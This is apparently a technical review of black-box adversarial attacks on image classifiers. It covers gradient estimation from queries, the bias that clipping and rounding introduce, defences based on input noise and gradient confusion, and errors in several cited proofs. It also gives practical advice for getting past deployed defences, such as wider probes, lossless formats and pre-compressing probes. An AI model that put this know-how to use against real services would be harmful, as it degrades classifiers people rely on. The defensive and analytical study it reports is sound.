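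Sun and colleagues project each probe onto the perturbation budget and then onto [0,1] before sending it. But their formula for the estimate still uses the planned direction u and divides by 2h, without correcting for the projections. The estimate therefore has the bias described above, and the projection onto the budget extends that bias to pixels with values far from 0 and 1. Probes don't need to stay within the budget, so clipping them to [0,1] would have been enough on its own.

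In their main setting, the budget is 8/255 (about 0.0314) and the Adam learning rate is 0.03. Adam's first step moves a pixel by the learning rate, whatever the size of its estimated slope, so this step uses almost the whole budget. From the second step onwards, nearly every pixel is close to one end of its allowed interval. For probe radii of one to four grey levels, the factor at the second step is between about 0.48 and 0.64 for both white and mid-grey pixels.

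Because the factor is so similar everywhere, omitting the correction shortens the estimate but barely changes its direction, and Adam's scaling makes the length unimportant. But the score differences also shrink by about half, which is a drawback when the score is computed from text, because the text may not change at all. The results cannot show how much this matters because none of the nine English pages in the pilot experiment reached the threshold for success. With only 80 random directions per attack, random error is probably a much larger obstacle than the bias.

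### Keeping the image away from the limits

If the current image stays far enough inside the limits, no probe crosses them and no correction is necessary. This approach comes from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated decisions in which the player learns the result of each choice but nothing about the alternatives. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2008; first presented in 2005) gives the example of a company that decides every week how much to spend on each of d advertising channels and then sees only its total profit.

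The cost function may change every week, so the player gets only one score per function and cannot compare two scores from the same function. Flaxman and colleagues estimate the gradient from this single score, as (d/h) f(x + hu)u. The estimate is very noisy, but it averages to the gradient of a blurred version of f. Each probe is also a decision the player actually makes, so it has to be feasible.

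Their algorithm therefore keeps the centre of its probes in (1 − α)S, a copy of the feasible set S shrunk towards the origin by a fraction α. If S is convex and contains a ball of radius r around the origin, then a ball of radius αr around any point of the shrunken copy lies inside S. Each point of that smaller ball is a weighted average of two points of S, with weights 1 − α and α, and a convex set contains all such averages.

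The shrunken set may exclude the best decision x*, but it still contains the point (1 − α)x*. For a convex cost function, the cost at that point is at most the weighted average of the costs at x* and at the origin. If all costs lie between −C and C, the player therefore loses at most 2αC per round from the shrinking.

For images, the natural centre is the mid-grey image with every pixel at ½. The largest ball around it inside the pixel limits has radius ½, so a probe radius h requires α = 2h. The shrunken set then consists of the images whose pixels all lie between h and 1 − h.

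This margin is much larger than necessary for large images, because it covers a direction that puts its entire length into one pixel, while a random direction spreads its length over all of them. NES on Inception-v3 with σ = 0.001 has a Euclidean probe radius of about 0.52, and no pixel can be 0.52 away from both 0 and 1. It is more sensible to base the margin on how far each pixel moves. SPSA moves every pixel by exactly σ, so a margin of σ is enough. For Gaussian directions, a margin of 5σ covers all but about one in 1.7 million pixel displacements.

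A margin m rules out every image with a pixel within m of a limit, which often includes the original. For an MNIST digit, the attacker would have to brighten the black background by m before starting the attack, which would exceed the budget if m is larger than ε. A small margin weakens the attack only slightly. If f is linear, the margin reduces the achievable increase in f by at most m|g_i| at each affected pixel, whereas a pixel with room for the full budget could contribute ε|g_i|. With m = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the total reduction is at most 2% of the increase that the budget would permit without pixel limits. The bound by Flaxman and colleagues does not apply here, because the scores of a neural network are not convex functions of the image.

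An attacker can avoid this loss by leaving the current image at the limit and moving only the centre of the probes inward by m. This option is open to an attacker because any probe uses just one query, whereas a bandit player is scored on every probe as a decision. Each pair of probes then keeps its full separation at every pixel. The estimate is of the gradient at the shifted centre, which differs slightly from the gradient at the current image because of curvature. When m is proportional to the probe radius, this error is of order h, the same as for a one-sided difference, and the attacker can still reach every feasible image.

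### Sampling that follows the room

A sphere has the same radius in every direction, so if it has to fit inside the feasible set, the pixel with the least room determines its size, even if every other pixel could move much further. Estimates from single scores involve dividing by the probe radius. When any pixel is near a limit, the radius is small and the random error in these estimates becomes very large.

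Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin, in *Competing in the Dark*, a 2008 paper on bandit optimisation with linear costs, replace the sphere with an ellipsoid that is narrow where there is little room and wide where there is more. They build it from a barrier function, which is finite inside the feasible set and rises to infinity at its boundary. For a pixel with room r⁺ upward and r⁻ downward, the standard barrier is −ln r⁺ − ln r⁻. Its second derivative is 1/(r⁺)² + 1/(r⁻)², and the ellipsoid's half-width along this pixel is

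b_i = 1 / √(1/(r⁺)² + 1/(r⁻)²).

The Dikin ellipsoid's half-width along each pixel's axis is always less than the distance from that pixel's current value to its nearer limit, but never less than 0.7 times that distance. A general theorem guarantees that the whole ellipsoid lies within the pixel limits.

In each round, the algorithm picks one axis of the ellipsoid at random and queries one of its two ends. In a pixel box the axes are the individual pixels, so the query is x + b_ie_i or x − b_ie_i with equal probability. The algorithm multiplies the score by d/b_i, gives it the sign of the displacement and enters it as the estimate for pixel i, with zeros elsewhere. For a linear f, averaging over the two ends gives

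d [f(x + b_ie_i) − f(x − b_ie_i)] / (2b_i) = d g_i.

The algorithm picks each pixel with probability 1/d, so the estimate averages to g. Dividing by the distance actually travelled keeps the estimate unbiased, no matter how unequal the half-widths are.

Near a limit, b_i is small and the estimate can be very large. However, the same barrier has curvature 1/b_i² along pixel i, which shrinks the step. With a learning rate η, the average step in that pixel is approximately ηb_i²g_i, so a large estimate near a limit moves the pixel only slightly. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the next point always lies within a scaled-down copy of the current ellipsoid. The image can therefore approach a limit but never reach it, so b_i never becomes zero.

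Controlling the noise this way helps greatly in theory. The player's regret, which is the total cost minus that of the best fixed decision, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds T. For the method of Flaxman and colleagues, the bound grows as T^(3/4) if the costs change at a limited rate and as T^(5/6) if they are only bounded. These guarantees are of little use to an attacker, though. For a cube with 784 dimensions, Flaxman and colleagues' theorem for bounded costs starts to apply after about a billion rounds. The bound of Abernethy and colleagues needs roughly 850 billion rounds to improve on the trivial bound, which is the regret if every round goes as badly as possible.

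### Limit-aware RGF

Yeh and colleagues also fit an ellipsoid to the room each pixel has within its limits, in a method they call limit-aware RGF. They draw r from the unit sphere and multiply each entry by a factor b_i, so that u_i = b_i r_i. They then use u in the ordinary RGF formula, without a barrier function and without dividing by b_i.

The average of this estimate follows from the same calculation as for the sphere, except that each product u_j u_i now equals b_j b_i r_j r_i. Only the term with j = i survives the averaging, which leaves

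E[ĝ_i] = b_i² g_i / d.

Limit-aware RGF therefore estimates a gradient in which each pixel's component is weighted by b_i². One factor of b_i enters because the probe moves the pixel by a distance proportional to b_i, and the other because the attacker multiplies the measured slope by that displacement, so a pixel with half as much room to move as another gets a quarter of the weight.

The reweighted gradient still points uphill, since its dot product with g is a sum of the terms b_i² g_i² and cannot be negative. It is the direction of steepest ascent if the attacker measures each pixel's change relative to its room b_i, so that a step has length √(sum of (step_i/b_i)²). The expected step of Abernethy and colleagues has the same weights, but they estimate the true gradient and use the barrier to shape the step, while Yeh and colleagues put the weights into the estimate.

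According to Appendix B of their paper, RGF approximates the gradient only if the sampling distribution has a zero mean and an equal spread along every axis. The ellipsoid meets only the first requirement, although they say it meets both. Its mean is zero because opposite directions are equally likely, but its spread along pixel i is proportional to b_i², so the spread differs between pixels whose factors differ.

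Does the reweighting make a single estimate more accurate? For q much smaller than d, its squared cosine with the true gradient is approximately

(q/d) × (average of b_i² weighted by g_i²) / (plain average of b_i²).

If room and gradient are unrelated, the two averages are equal and the ellipsoid is no more accurate than the sphere. The ellipsoid is more accurate than the sphere when pixels with more room have larger slopes, and less accurate when they have smaller ones. Yeh and colleagues do not measure how room and gradient are related. If the attacker sets b_i to 1 for a group of m pixels and to zero for the rest, the formula becomes ρq/m, the earlier result for a search in a smaller space.

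One reason besides accuracy to give saturated pixels less weight is that if f rises in the outward direction at such a pixel, the attacker cannot use that part of the gradient. How far to reduce the weight depends on the definition of b_i.

### Which room does b_i measure?

The printed definition is b_i = (Ω_i⁺, Ω_i⁻)/2, where Ω_i⁺ and Ω_i⁻ are the room to move up and down. The comma makes the formula ambiguous.

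If the comma stands for a plus sign, b_i is half the width of the pixel's interval. Moving the pixel closer to one limit takes it equally far from the other, so b_i stays the same throughout the attack, and their algorithm would have no reason to recompute b at every iteration. The ellipsoid would also extend outside the feasible set, because it is centred on the current image and reaches equally far above and below each pixel's value. A pixel at its upper limit would still receive upward probes of the full half-width.

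In the main text, Yeh and colleagues require that projection leave every sampled direction unchanged, so b_i can be no larger than the smaller of the two rooms. This reading also explains why the algorithm recomputes b, but not why it divides by 2. A serious drawback is that b_i is zero at a saturated pixel, so the random directions neither measure nor move the pixel, even though its whole interval is available on the other side.

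The table compares the two readings with the Dikin ellipsoid for a budget of 8/255.

| Original value | Current value | Room up | Room down | Half the interval | Smaller room | Dikin half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |

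Under the half-interval reading, limit-aware RGF differs little from plain RGF on most photographs. Every pixel that starts at least ε from both 0 and 1 has b_i = ε, and a pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 has b_i = ε/2. The weights b_i² therefore vary by a factor of four at most, and they depend only on the original image. If the attacker also clips the probes, a pixel that started at a limit and is still there drops from a quarter to an eighth of the weight of a pixel with b_i = ε that is away from the limits. With plain RGF, clipping would reduce the pixel's weight only to one half.

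The smaller-room reading changes the search much more, and it can leave pixels stuck at the wrong limit. Early estimates are so noisy that they get only slightly more than half the signs right, about 50.4% with 50 directions on Inception-v3 if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed. A first step large enough to push pixels to their limits would send almost half of them the wrong way, and the random directions could never bring them back. Abernethy and colleagues avoid this only because their barrier keeps every pixel away from its limits. Yeh and colleagues clip the image after each step, so pixels can land exactly on their limits. Their attack has other components that may free a stuck pixel, including a prior direction computed from the model's output.

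Under a third reading, which follows the comma literally, upward and downward moves are scaled separately, each by half the distance to the pixel limit in that direction. All directions then stay inside the feasible set, and a saturated pixel can still move inward. But the directions no longer average to zero, because they are biased towards the middle of each interval. With one-sided differences, this bias adds a false component to the average estimate, which the zero-mean condition in the appendix is meant to prevent.

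It is unclear from the paper alone which definition produced its results. In any case, the reported effect of this component is small. Adding it to two attacks, with nothing else changed, raised the success rate of one by one percentage point and lowered that of the other by one.

### Does the estimate itself stay within the limits?

Yeh and colleagues also claim that if every sampled direction respects the limits, the estimated gradient does too. Their proof is that the estimate is a weighted sum of the directions and the feasible set is convex.

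Convexity guarantees this only for weighted averages, whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In the RGF estimate, the weights are the measured slopes divided by q, and a slope can be negative or greater than 1.

The estimate for a pixel can exceed the available room or point out of the feasible set. Suppose a pixel can increase by at most 0.02 and the attacker samples a single direction with u_i = 0.02. If the measured slope is 5, the estimate for this pixel is 0.1, five times the available room. Now suppose the pixel is at its upper limit and the direction moves it inward, with u_i = −0.05. If the slope of f along this direction is −1, the estimate is +0.05, which points out of the feasible set.

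The claim does hold under two stronger conditions. Each direction must remain feasible when reversed, and each slope times the learning rate must lie between −1 and 1. The smaller-room reading satisfies the first condition, but no choice of b_i limits the slopes. Yeh and colleagues' attack also clips each step and then tries to recover the length that clipping removed, which a valid proof would have made unnecessary at their learning rate of 1.

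Their printed algorithm does not clip the probes but passes x + hu directly to the model. It uses one-sided differences, although the formula in the main text is two-sided. The line that adds each measurement to the estimate also omits the multiplication by u, presumably a misprint. Under the half-interval reading, a saturated pixel in such a probe can exceed 1. A network on the attacker's own computer will accept that value and return a score, so the experiment avoids the bias from clipping. An attacker cannot send such a value to a commercial service that takes ordinary image files.

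## How far should a probe reach when pixels are whole numbers and scores are noisy?

The probe radius h must be small enough that f is nearly linear between the two probes, but large enough that the change in f can be distinguished from errors in the scores. Rounding in image files also sets a minimum h, and some defences deliberately make the scores less reliable.

### Curvature against noise

For smooth f, the two-sided difference along a pixel has an error of (h²/6) f‴. Suppose each score also contains an independent random error with standard deviation τ. The difference between two scores then has a random error of √2·τ, and dividing by 2h turns this into τ/(√2·h). Halving h cuts the curvature error to a quarter but doubles the noise error. The mean squared error,

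(h² f‴/6)² + τ²/(2h²),

is smallest at h = (3τ/|f‴|)^(1/3).

For f‴ = 3 and τ = 0.000001, the errors are as follows.

| Probe radius h | Curvature error | Noise error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000000005 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.000007 |

The best radius is 0.01. If the noise were a thousand times larger, the best radius would be 0.1 and the total error would be a hundred times larger.

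Even if a service adds no noise, its scores are slightly noisy because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks, neighbouring values near 10 are about 0.000001 apart. Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001 in all their experiments with ZOO. They state that their error estimate of order h² leaves out limited numerical precision. They also argue that an attack rarely needs an accurate gradient, since some attacks succeed with only its signs. The example partly supports this argument, because the noise error at h = 0.0001 is about 80 times the smallest achievable total error but would rarely reverse the sign of a slope much larger than 0.01.

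With random directions, noise lowers the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. Let r be the variance of the noise in a measured slope divided by the variance of the slope itself. For q much smaller than d, the average squared cosine falls from q/d to

(q/d) / (1 + r).

Noise as large as the slope (r = 1) therefore doubles the number of directions the attacker needs. For Gaussian directions that move a typical pixel by σ,

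r = τ² / (2σ²‖g‖²),

so doubling σ cuts r to a quarter. Random directions also cope with noise much better than single pixels do. Moving all of Inception-v3's 268,203 pixels by about 0.001 typically changes the score 518 times as much as moving one pixel by 0.001.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

In an 8-bit image file, consecutive pixel values differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039. ZOO's probe radius is only 2.6% of this distance. If an attacker starts from a photograph and saves the probes x + he_i and x − he_i as 8-bit files, rounding returns pixel i to its original value in both, so the files are identical and the estimated slope is zero at every pixel. Chen and colleagues avoided this because they ran the network themselves and could give it unrounded pixel values.

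Keeping the current image in real numbers between queries helps little. A pixel may then lie between two grey levels, but the saved probes differ only if a rounding threshold falls between them, which happens about 5% of the time. In those cases, the probes differ by a whole grey level instead of 0.0002, so the estimated slope is about 20 times too large.

NES with σ = 0.001 fares better, though rounding changes its probes a great deal. Starting from an 8-bit image, about 95% of the pixels move by less than half a level and return to their original values, while nearly all the others move by exactly one level. If the attacker still multiplies the measured slope by the planned direction u, the cosine falls to about 0.52 of its usual value, and the attack needs 3.7 times as many directions. Multiplying by the rounded displacement avoids this loss. (The same substitution added bias with clipped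 probes, but rounding treats all pixels alike if they start on whole levels.)

SPSA offers a simpler solution. With σ = 1/255, it moves every pixel up or down by exactly one level, so rounding changes nothing.

### What an attacker can assume about the input

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, assume that the attacker knows the service's input format but not how it prepares images for its network. Some systems divide each whole-number pixel value i by 255 and subtract 0.5, others compute 2i/255 − 1, and others subtract the average of the training images. An attacker who submits ordinary image files does not need to know which rule applies. Bu and colleagues point out that ZOO's code calls the target's preparation step, so it assumes more knowledge than a black-box attacker would have.

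Bu and colleagues also rounded the finished images from 20 published tools to whole pixel values, which lowered the success rates of 14 tools. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the success rate fell from 100% to 53% for NES, from 58% to 6% for ZOO, and from 94% to 11% for the Bandit attack, which uses earlier gradient estimates as a prior. They warn against ranking the tools by these figures because the settings differed.

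Rounding can undo an attack in two ways. It restores any pixel that has moved less than half a level from its original whole number. The full-access attack with an average distortion of 0.37 on Inception-v3 moved a typical pixel by only about 0.18 of a level, so rounding would erase most of the change. Rounding can also push an image that has only just crossed into another class back across the boundary. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that this happens to attacks that stop close to the boundary, and that rounding has almost no effect when the perturbation is large. Bu and colleagues saw the same problem with two full-access attacks that had lost nothing to rounding until a search for the boundary was switched on, after which both lost 90% of their successes.

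These tests overstate the problem for an attacker who rounds every image before sending it, because the service has then already scored the rounded image. But they also leave out the effect of rounding the probes, since only the finished images were rounded.

An attack image that fails after rounding can be repaired in several ways. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel of the rounded image at a time, by whole levels, until the attack works again. This search uses the network's gradient so often that Bu and colleagues consider it hard to adapt to black-box attacks. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide how to round each pixel. A black-box attacker could try this with an estimated gradient, though many of the gradient's signs would be wrong. Bu and colleagues tried larger perturbations, fixed step sizes and a larger lead for the wrong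 class. These changes helped three of the nine tools they adjusted, but required more queries or made the perturbation more visible. Their own attack, which searches only whole-number images and does not estimate a gradient, succeeded on close to 100% of images.

The perturbation budget should also be a whole number of levels. The common budget of 0.05 equals 12.75 levels, so a full-budget change to a pixel may round to 13 levels and exceed the budget. A budget of 12/255 avoids this.

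Lossy compression makes the probes less predictable. JPEG describes each 8 × 8 block of an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, so a change to one pixel can vanish or spread across the block. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy found in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) that compression often undid much of the damage from small perturbations but not from larger ones. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), which proposes JPEG compression as a defence, the attacks' effect fell most steeply between no compression and quality 100, the mildest setting. Both papers tested finished adversarial images, but a faint probe is at least as easy to erase. If the service accepts a lossless format such as PNG, the attacker should use it. Otherwise, the attacker can compress and reopen each probe before sending it, to see roughly which displacement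 will reach the network.

### Adding random noise to each query

A defender can also increase the noise on purpose. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every pixel of each incoming image before classifying it. If f is close to linear over these distances, the noise changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation ν‖g‖. Putting this in place of τ gives

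r = ν² / (2σ²).

The gradient cancels, so r depends only on the ratio of the defender's noise ν to the attacker's probe radius σ. With ν = 0.02 and σ = 0.001, r is 200, and the attacker needs about 201 times as many directions as without the defence. Qin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a convergence bound for one-sided differences, where the number of queries grows with (ν/σ + 0.71)².

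Qin and colleagues tested seven attacks, three that estimate gradients and four that try changes and keep those that help. The attacks were untargeted and could use up to 10,000 queries per image. Most used a per-pixel budget of 0.05. For the comparison below, they tuned the probe radius and the number of repeated queries in the attacker's favour. The network was ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Square is a random search that changes square patches of the image.

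| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES failures | Bandit failures | Square failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Noise, ν = 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

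Adversarial training means training the network on adversarial examples. Noise alone reduced accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and about three quarters of the NES attacks still succeeded. On CIFAR-10, noise with ν = 0.02 reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%, and only 5% of NES attacks failed.

### Averaging and wider probes

An attacker can send each probe M times and average the scores, which divides r by M. But each direction then needs M times as many queries, and the attacker could use the extra queries to try new directions instead. By the formula for the squared cosine, trying new directions is better by a factor of (M + r)/(1 + r), which is never less than 1. For M = 10 and r = 200, this factor is only 1.04, so averaging should make little difference to NES when the total number of queries is fixed.

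Experiments by Qin and colleagues roughly agree. With ν = 0.02, σ = 0.001 and a limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten repeats of each query raised the NES failure rate on ImageNet from 76.2% to 78.1% and lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.4% to 44.3%. When they raised the limit to 100,000 queries to allow for the repeats, the ImageNet rate fell to 69.1%, but successful attacks used 7,582 queries on average, compared with 2,532 without averaging.

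Averaging helped Square much more than NES. Square's failure rate on ImageNet fell from 35.3% to 17.1% under the fixed limit, while the average number of queries in successful attacks rose from 93 to 328. NES already averages over many directions, but Square keeps or rejects each change after a single comparison, so a change accepted by mistake stays in the image until a later one happens to undo it.

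NES can counter the defence with far fewer queries by using wider probes. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers r from 200 to 2, so the attacker needs 3 times as many directions as without the defence, instead of 201 times, and no extra queries per direction. On CIFAR-10, almost no NES attack failed when the attacker's probes and the defender's noise were both 0.01. But probes can be too wide. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for Bandit.

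A defense can also add noise to the model's output. Boundary Defense (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds it to the logits. The size of this noise does not depend on the gradient, so it hides small slopes better than large ones. Wider probes reduce its effect in the same way.

### Gradient confusion

With random noise, the gradient estimate still points in the right direction on average. Javeri and colleagues instead try to make it systematically wrong. Their Gradient Confusion Defense leaves the network unchanged and alters the probabilities the service returns. For each query, it computes how every logit depends on the pixels and finds the true gradient of the gap between the two leading classes. It then searches for a nearby set of probabilities whose implied gradient points as far as possible from the true one. The changes can total at most 0.5 across all classes. Finally, it rescales the probabilities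 to add up to 1 and, if another class has taken the lead, swaps that class's probability with the original leader's to restore the label.

Javeri and colleagues tested it with untargeted attacks limited to 1,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget of 0.05. The SignHunter attack estimates only the signs of the gradient.

| | No defence | Input noise, ν = 0.01 | Noise of 1.0 on the logits | Gradient confusion |
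|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 98.0% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 28.1% |
| Square | 99.4% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 66.5% | 38.8% | 14.5% |
| Loss of clean accuracy | – | 1% | 0.6% | 0% |

On ImageNet, gradient confusion lowered the Bandit attack's success rate against ResNet-50 from 87.1% to 35.7%. Against ViT-B/16, a transformer network, it lowered the Square attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%. AAA, a 2022 defence that also reshapes the scores, was more effective against Square on ViT-B/16, lowering its success rate to 26.7%.

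Clean accuracy stays the same because the label never changes, but users who rely on the probabilities get less accurate ones. On ImageNet, the returned values differed from the true ones by 0.58 on average, summed over the classes, compared with 0.11 for input noise. This average exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, perhaps because the rescaling and swapping come after the search. Javeri and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 15%, which seems low, since computing a gradient usually takes at least about as long as classifying the image.

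Their explanation for the results is incomplete. Two functions can have similar values and very different slopes, and the defence itself depends on this fact. Yet the search assumes that altered logits close to the true ones also respond to the pixels in nearly the same way. The convergence argument relies on angles above 90 degrees between the exposed and true gradients, but the measured averages for ten ImageNet photographs ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. An angle of 50 degrees multiplies the cosine by 0.64, which an attacker could offset with about 2.4 times as many directions while random error dominates. The altered scores may also jump between neighbouring images, because the defence solves a separate search problem for each one, and this would especially disturb short probes.

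Javeri and colleagues tested two ways to counter the defence, using the Square attack on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten answers for the same image succeeded 24.0% of the time, and Pendulum, which reverses the search direction when progress stalls, succeeded 30.1% of the time. Ordinary Square with a per-pixel budget did better than both, at 33.8%. Averaging could hardly have helped, because the defence always returns the same answer for the same image, so nine of every ten queries were wasted.

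They did not test wider probes or attacks with many more than 1,000 queries. Wider probes could help because the distortion of each score is bounded, so its effect on the measured slope shrinks as h grows. An attacker can also use only the label, which this defence never alters, but label-only attacks need far more queries.

### Wider probes and the pixel limits

Rounding and noise are both reasons to use wider probes, but wider probes push more pixels past their limits. If an image's pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a Gaussian probe pushes a fraction 0.8σ of them out of range on average. The table compares this fraction with the benefit of a wider probe against input noise of ν = 0.02.

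| σ | In grey levels | Directions needed, relative to no noise | Pixels out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 201 | 0.08% |
| 0.004 | 1 | 14 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 1.1 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 1.02 | 8% |

Most of the benefit comes before σ reaches 0.01, where fewer than 1% of the pixels cross a limit. At 0.05 the share is still only 4%, so clipping probably explains little of the rise in failures that Qin and colleagues observed between 0.01 and 0.05. Curvature is a more likely cause, since a typical probe at σ = 0.05 moves each pixel about as far as the whole perturbation budget allows. Pictures with large areas of near-black or near-white will have more pixels out of range than the table shows.

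Saturated pixels have a different best radius because clipping leaves them with a one-sided difference. After correction for the distance actually moved, this difference has a curvature error of (h/2) f″ and a noise error of √2·τ/h. With f″ = 3 and τ = 0.000001, the best radius is about 0.001, a tenth of the best radius in the earlier example, where the pixel had room on both sides. The smallest total error is 0.002, about 24 times as large as in that example. An 8-bit file cannot represent a move of 0.001, which is a quarter of a grey level, so the attacker has to move the pixel by at least one full level. The error then rises to about 0.006, almost all of it from curvature.

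## How does clipping change the direction of a step?

After estimating the gradient, the attacker adds a multiple of the estimate to the current image and clips the result to the feasible set. Clipping shortens the moves of some pixels and leaves the others unchanged, so the resulting step usually points in a different direction from the estimate.

### An example with four pixels

Take an image with four pixels, x = (1, 0.5, 0.98, 0), and a budget of 0.1 per pixel. Suppose for now that the attacker knows the exact gradient, g = (2, 1, 2, −1), and plans the step 0.03g. Each pixel's contribution to the expected rise in f is its gradient entry times its planned change.

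| Pixel | Value | Slope | Planned move | Room that way | Clipped move | Planned gain | Gain after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.03 | 0.1 | +0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 2 | +0.06 | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | | 0.30 | 0.07 |

The clipped step is (0, 0.03, 0.02, 0). The planned step pointed exactly along the gradient, but the clipped step is 52 degrees away from it, with a cosine of 0.61. The first-order gain, the dot product of g and the step, drops from 0.30 to 0.07.

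### How much of the loss could the attacker have avoided?

The fair comparison is with the best feasible step, because the planned step, which would gain 0.30, leads to an image that the attacker may not send. The planned step has a Euclidean length of 0.095. Among feasible steps of at most that length, the best leaves pixels 1 and 4 unchanged, raises pixel 3 by the 0.02 it has left, and uses the remaining length to raise pixel 2 by 0.093. This step gains 0.133. Of the 0.23 that clipping removed, 0.167 was therefore unavoidable for any method, and only 0.063 was avoidable.

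In this example, a step's cosine with the gradient is a poor predictor of its gain. The best feasible step has a cosine of 0.44, lower than the clipped step's 0.61, but its gain is almost twice as large. The highest cosine any feasible step can reach is 0.71, for moves in the proportions (0, 1, 2, 0). But pixel 3 reaches its limit when such a step is only 0.022 long, and the gain is then 0.05.

The avoidable 0.063 is a matter of length alone. The clipped step is 0.036 long, and no feasible step of that length or less gains more than 0.07. The same holds for any image when the attacker has the exact gradient and a per-pixel budget. Clipping then coincides with projection, so with step size η it returns the feasible step D that minimises

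‖D − ηg‖² = ‖D‖² − 2η g·D + η²‖g‖².

If another feasible step were no longer than D but had a larger dot product with g, it would make this expression smaller, which contradicts the choice of D.

A clipped step along the exact gradient also never points downhill. *Subspace Newton's Method for ℓ0-Regularized Optimization Problems with Box Constraint* (2025) proves a bound that, rewritten for an attacker who wants to raise f, becomes

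g·D ≥ ‖D‖²/η.

With a per-pixel budget, each clipped move keeps the sign of its slope and is at most η|g_i| long, so its gain |g_i||D_i| is at least D_i²/η. In the example, this lower bound is 0.043 and the actual gain is 0.07. The gain is zero only if clipping removes the whole step. In that case, every pixel with a non-zero slope is at a limit with its slope pointing outward, so no feasible step has a positive first-order gain.

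### Steps that use only the signs

Many attacks keep only the sign of each estimated slope. In the NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues, as *NATTACK* (2019) writes it, the attacker moves every pixel by the same amount η, up or down depending on the sign, and then projects the image onto the feasible set.

In the four-pixel example, a sign step of 0.03 would move the pixels by (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, −0.03). Clipping changes this to (0, 0.03, 0.02, 0), the same step as before. If the attacker measures a step by its largest single-pixel move, no allowed step of this size gains more than 0.07, so none of the shortfall from clipping is avoidable. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, prove this for exact gradients and a per-pixel budget. They show that the clipped sign step reaches an image with the largest first-order gain among all images that respect the budget and lie within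 η of the current image at every pixel. Their lemma leaves out the pixel limits, but the argument extends to them because it treats each pixel separately.

Weigand and colleagues also show that if f is smooth enough, some sequence of step sizes shrinking to zero produces paths that converge to a curve along which f rises as fast as the budget and the speed limit allow. With exact gradients, repeated clipping therefore doesn't stop the attack from approaching such a curve. They warn that the lemma doesn't carry over directly to budgets in other norms.

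### The claim that clipping misdirects an estimate

A black-box attacker clips an estimate ĝ instead of the exact gradient. Yeh and colleagues claim that this always does harm, and they base limit-aware RGF on the claim. Write clip(ĝ) for the part of the step ĝ that fits within each pixel's room. Their Proposition 1 states that

g·(clip(ĝ) − ĝ) ≤ 0,

so clipping can never increase the dot product between the step and the true gradient.

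The proof has three parts. The first shows that g·ĝ is at least zero, which is true for an RGF estimate when f is close to linear over the probe radius.

The second part, which is also correct, shows that ĝ·(clip(ĝ) − ĝ) is at most zero. If ĝ would raise a pixel too far, ĝ_i is positive and the correction clip(ĝ)_i − ĝ_i is negative. If ĝ would lower it too far, the signs reverse. Either way, the product is negative, and pixels that need no clipping contribute zero.

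The third part combines the two results:

g·(clip(ĝ) − ĝ) ≤ (g·ĝ) (ĝ·(clip(ĝ) − ĝ)) ≤ 0.

The second inequality follows from the earlier parts, but the first does not. g and ĝ are less than 90 degrees apart and the correction points against ĝ, but these two facts don't restrict the angle between the correction and g enough to prove the first inequality.

Clipping can increase a step's dot product with the true gradient g, even when the estimate ĝ has a positive dot product with g and the clipping correction has a negative dot product with ĝ. For example, let g = (1, −0.2) and ĝ = (0.5, 1), with the second pixel at its upper limit and enough room for the first to take its full step. Then g·ĝ = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the correction (0, −1) has a dot product of −1 with ĝ. Clipping leaves (0.5, 0), whose dot product with g is 0.5. The dot product rises by 0.2 because the estimate had the wrong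 sign at the second pixel and clipping removed that component.

An attacker could obtain this estimate by sampling a single direction proportional to (1, 2). The measured slope along that direction is positive, so the RGF estimate points the same way, and a suitable step size makes the step (0.5, 1).

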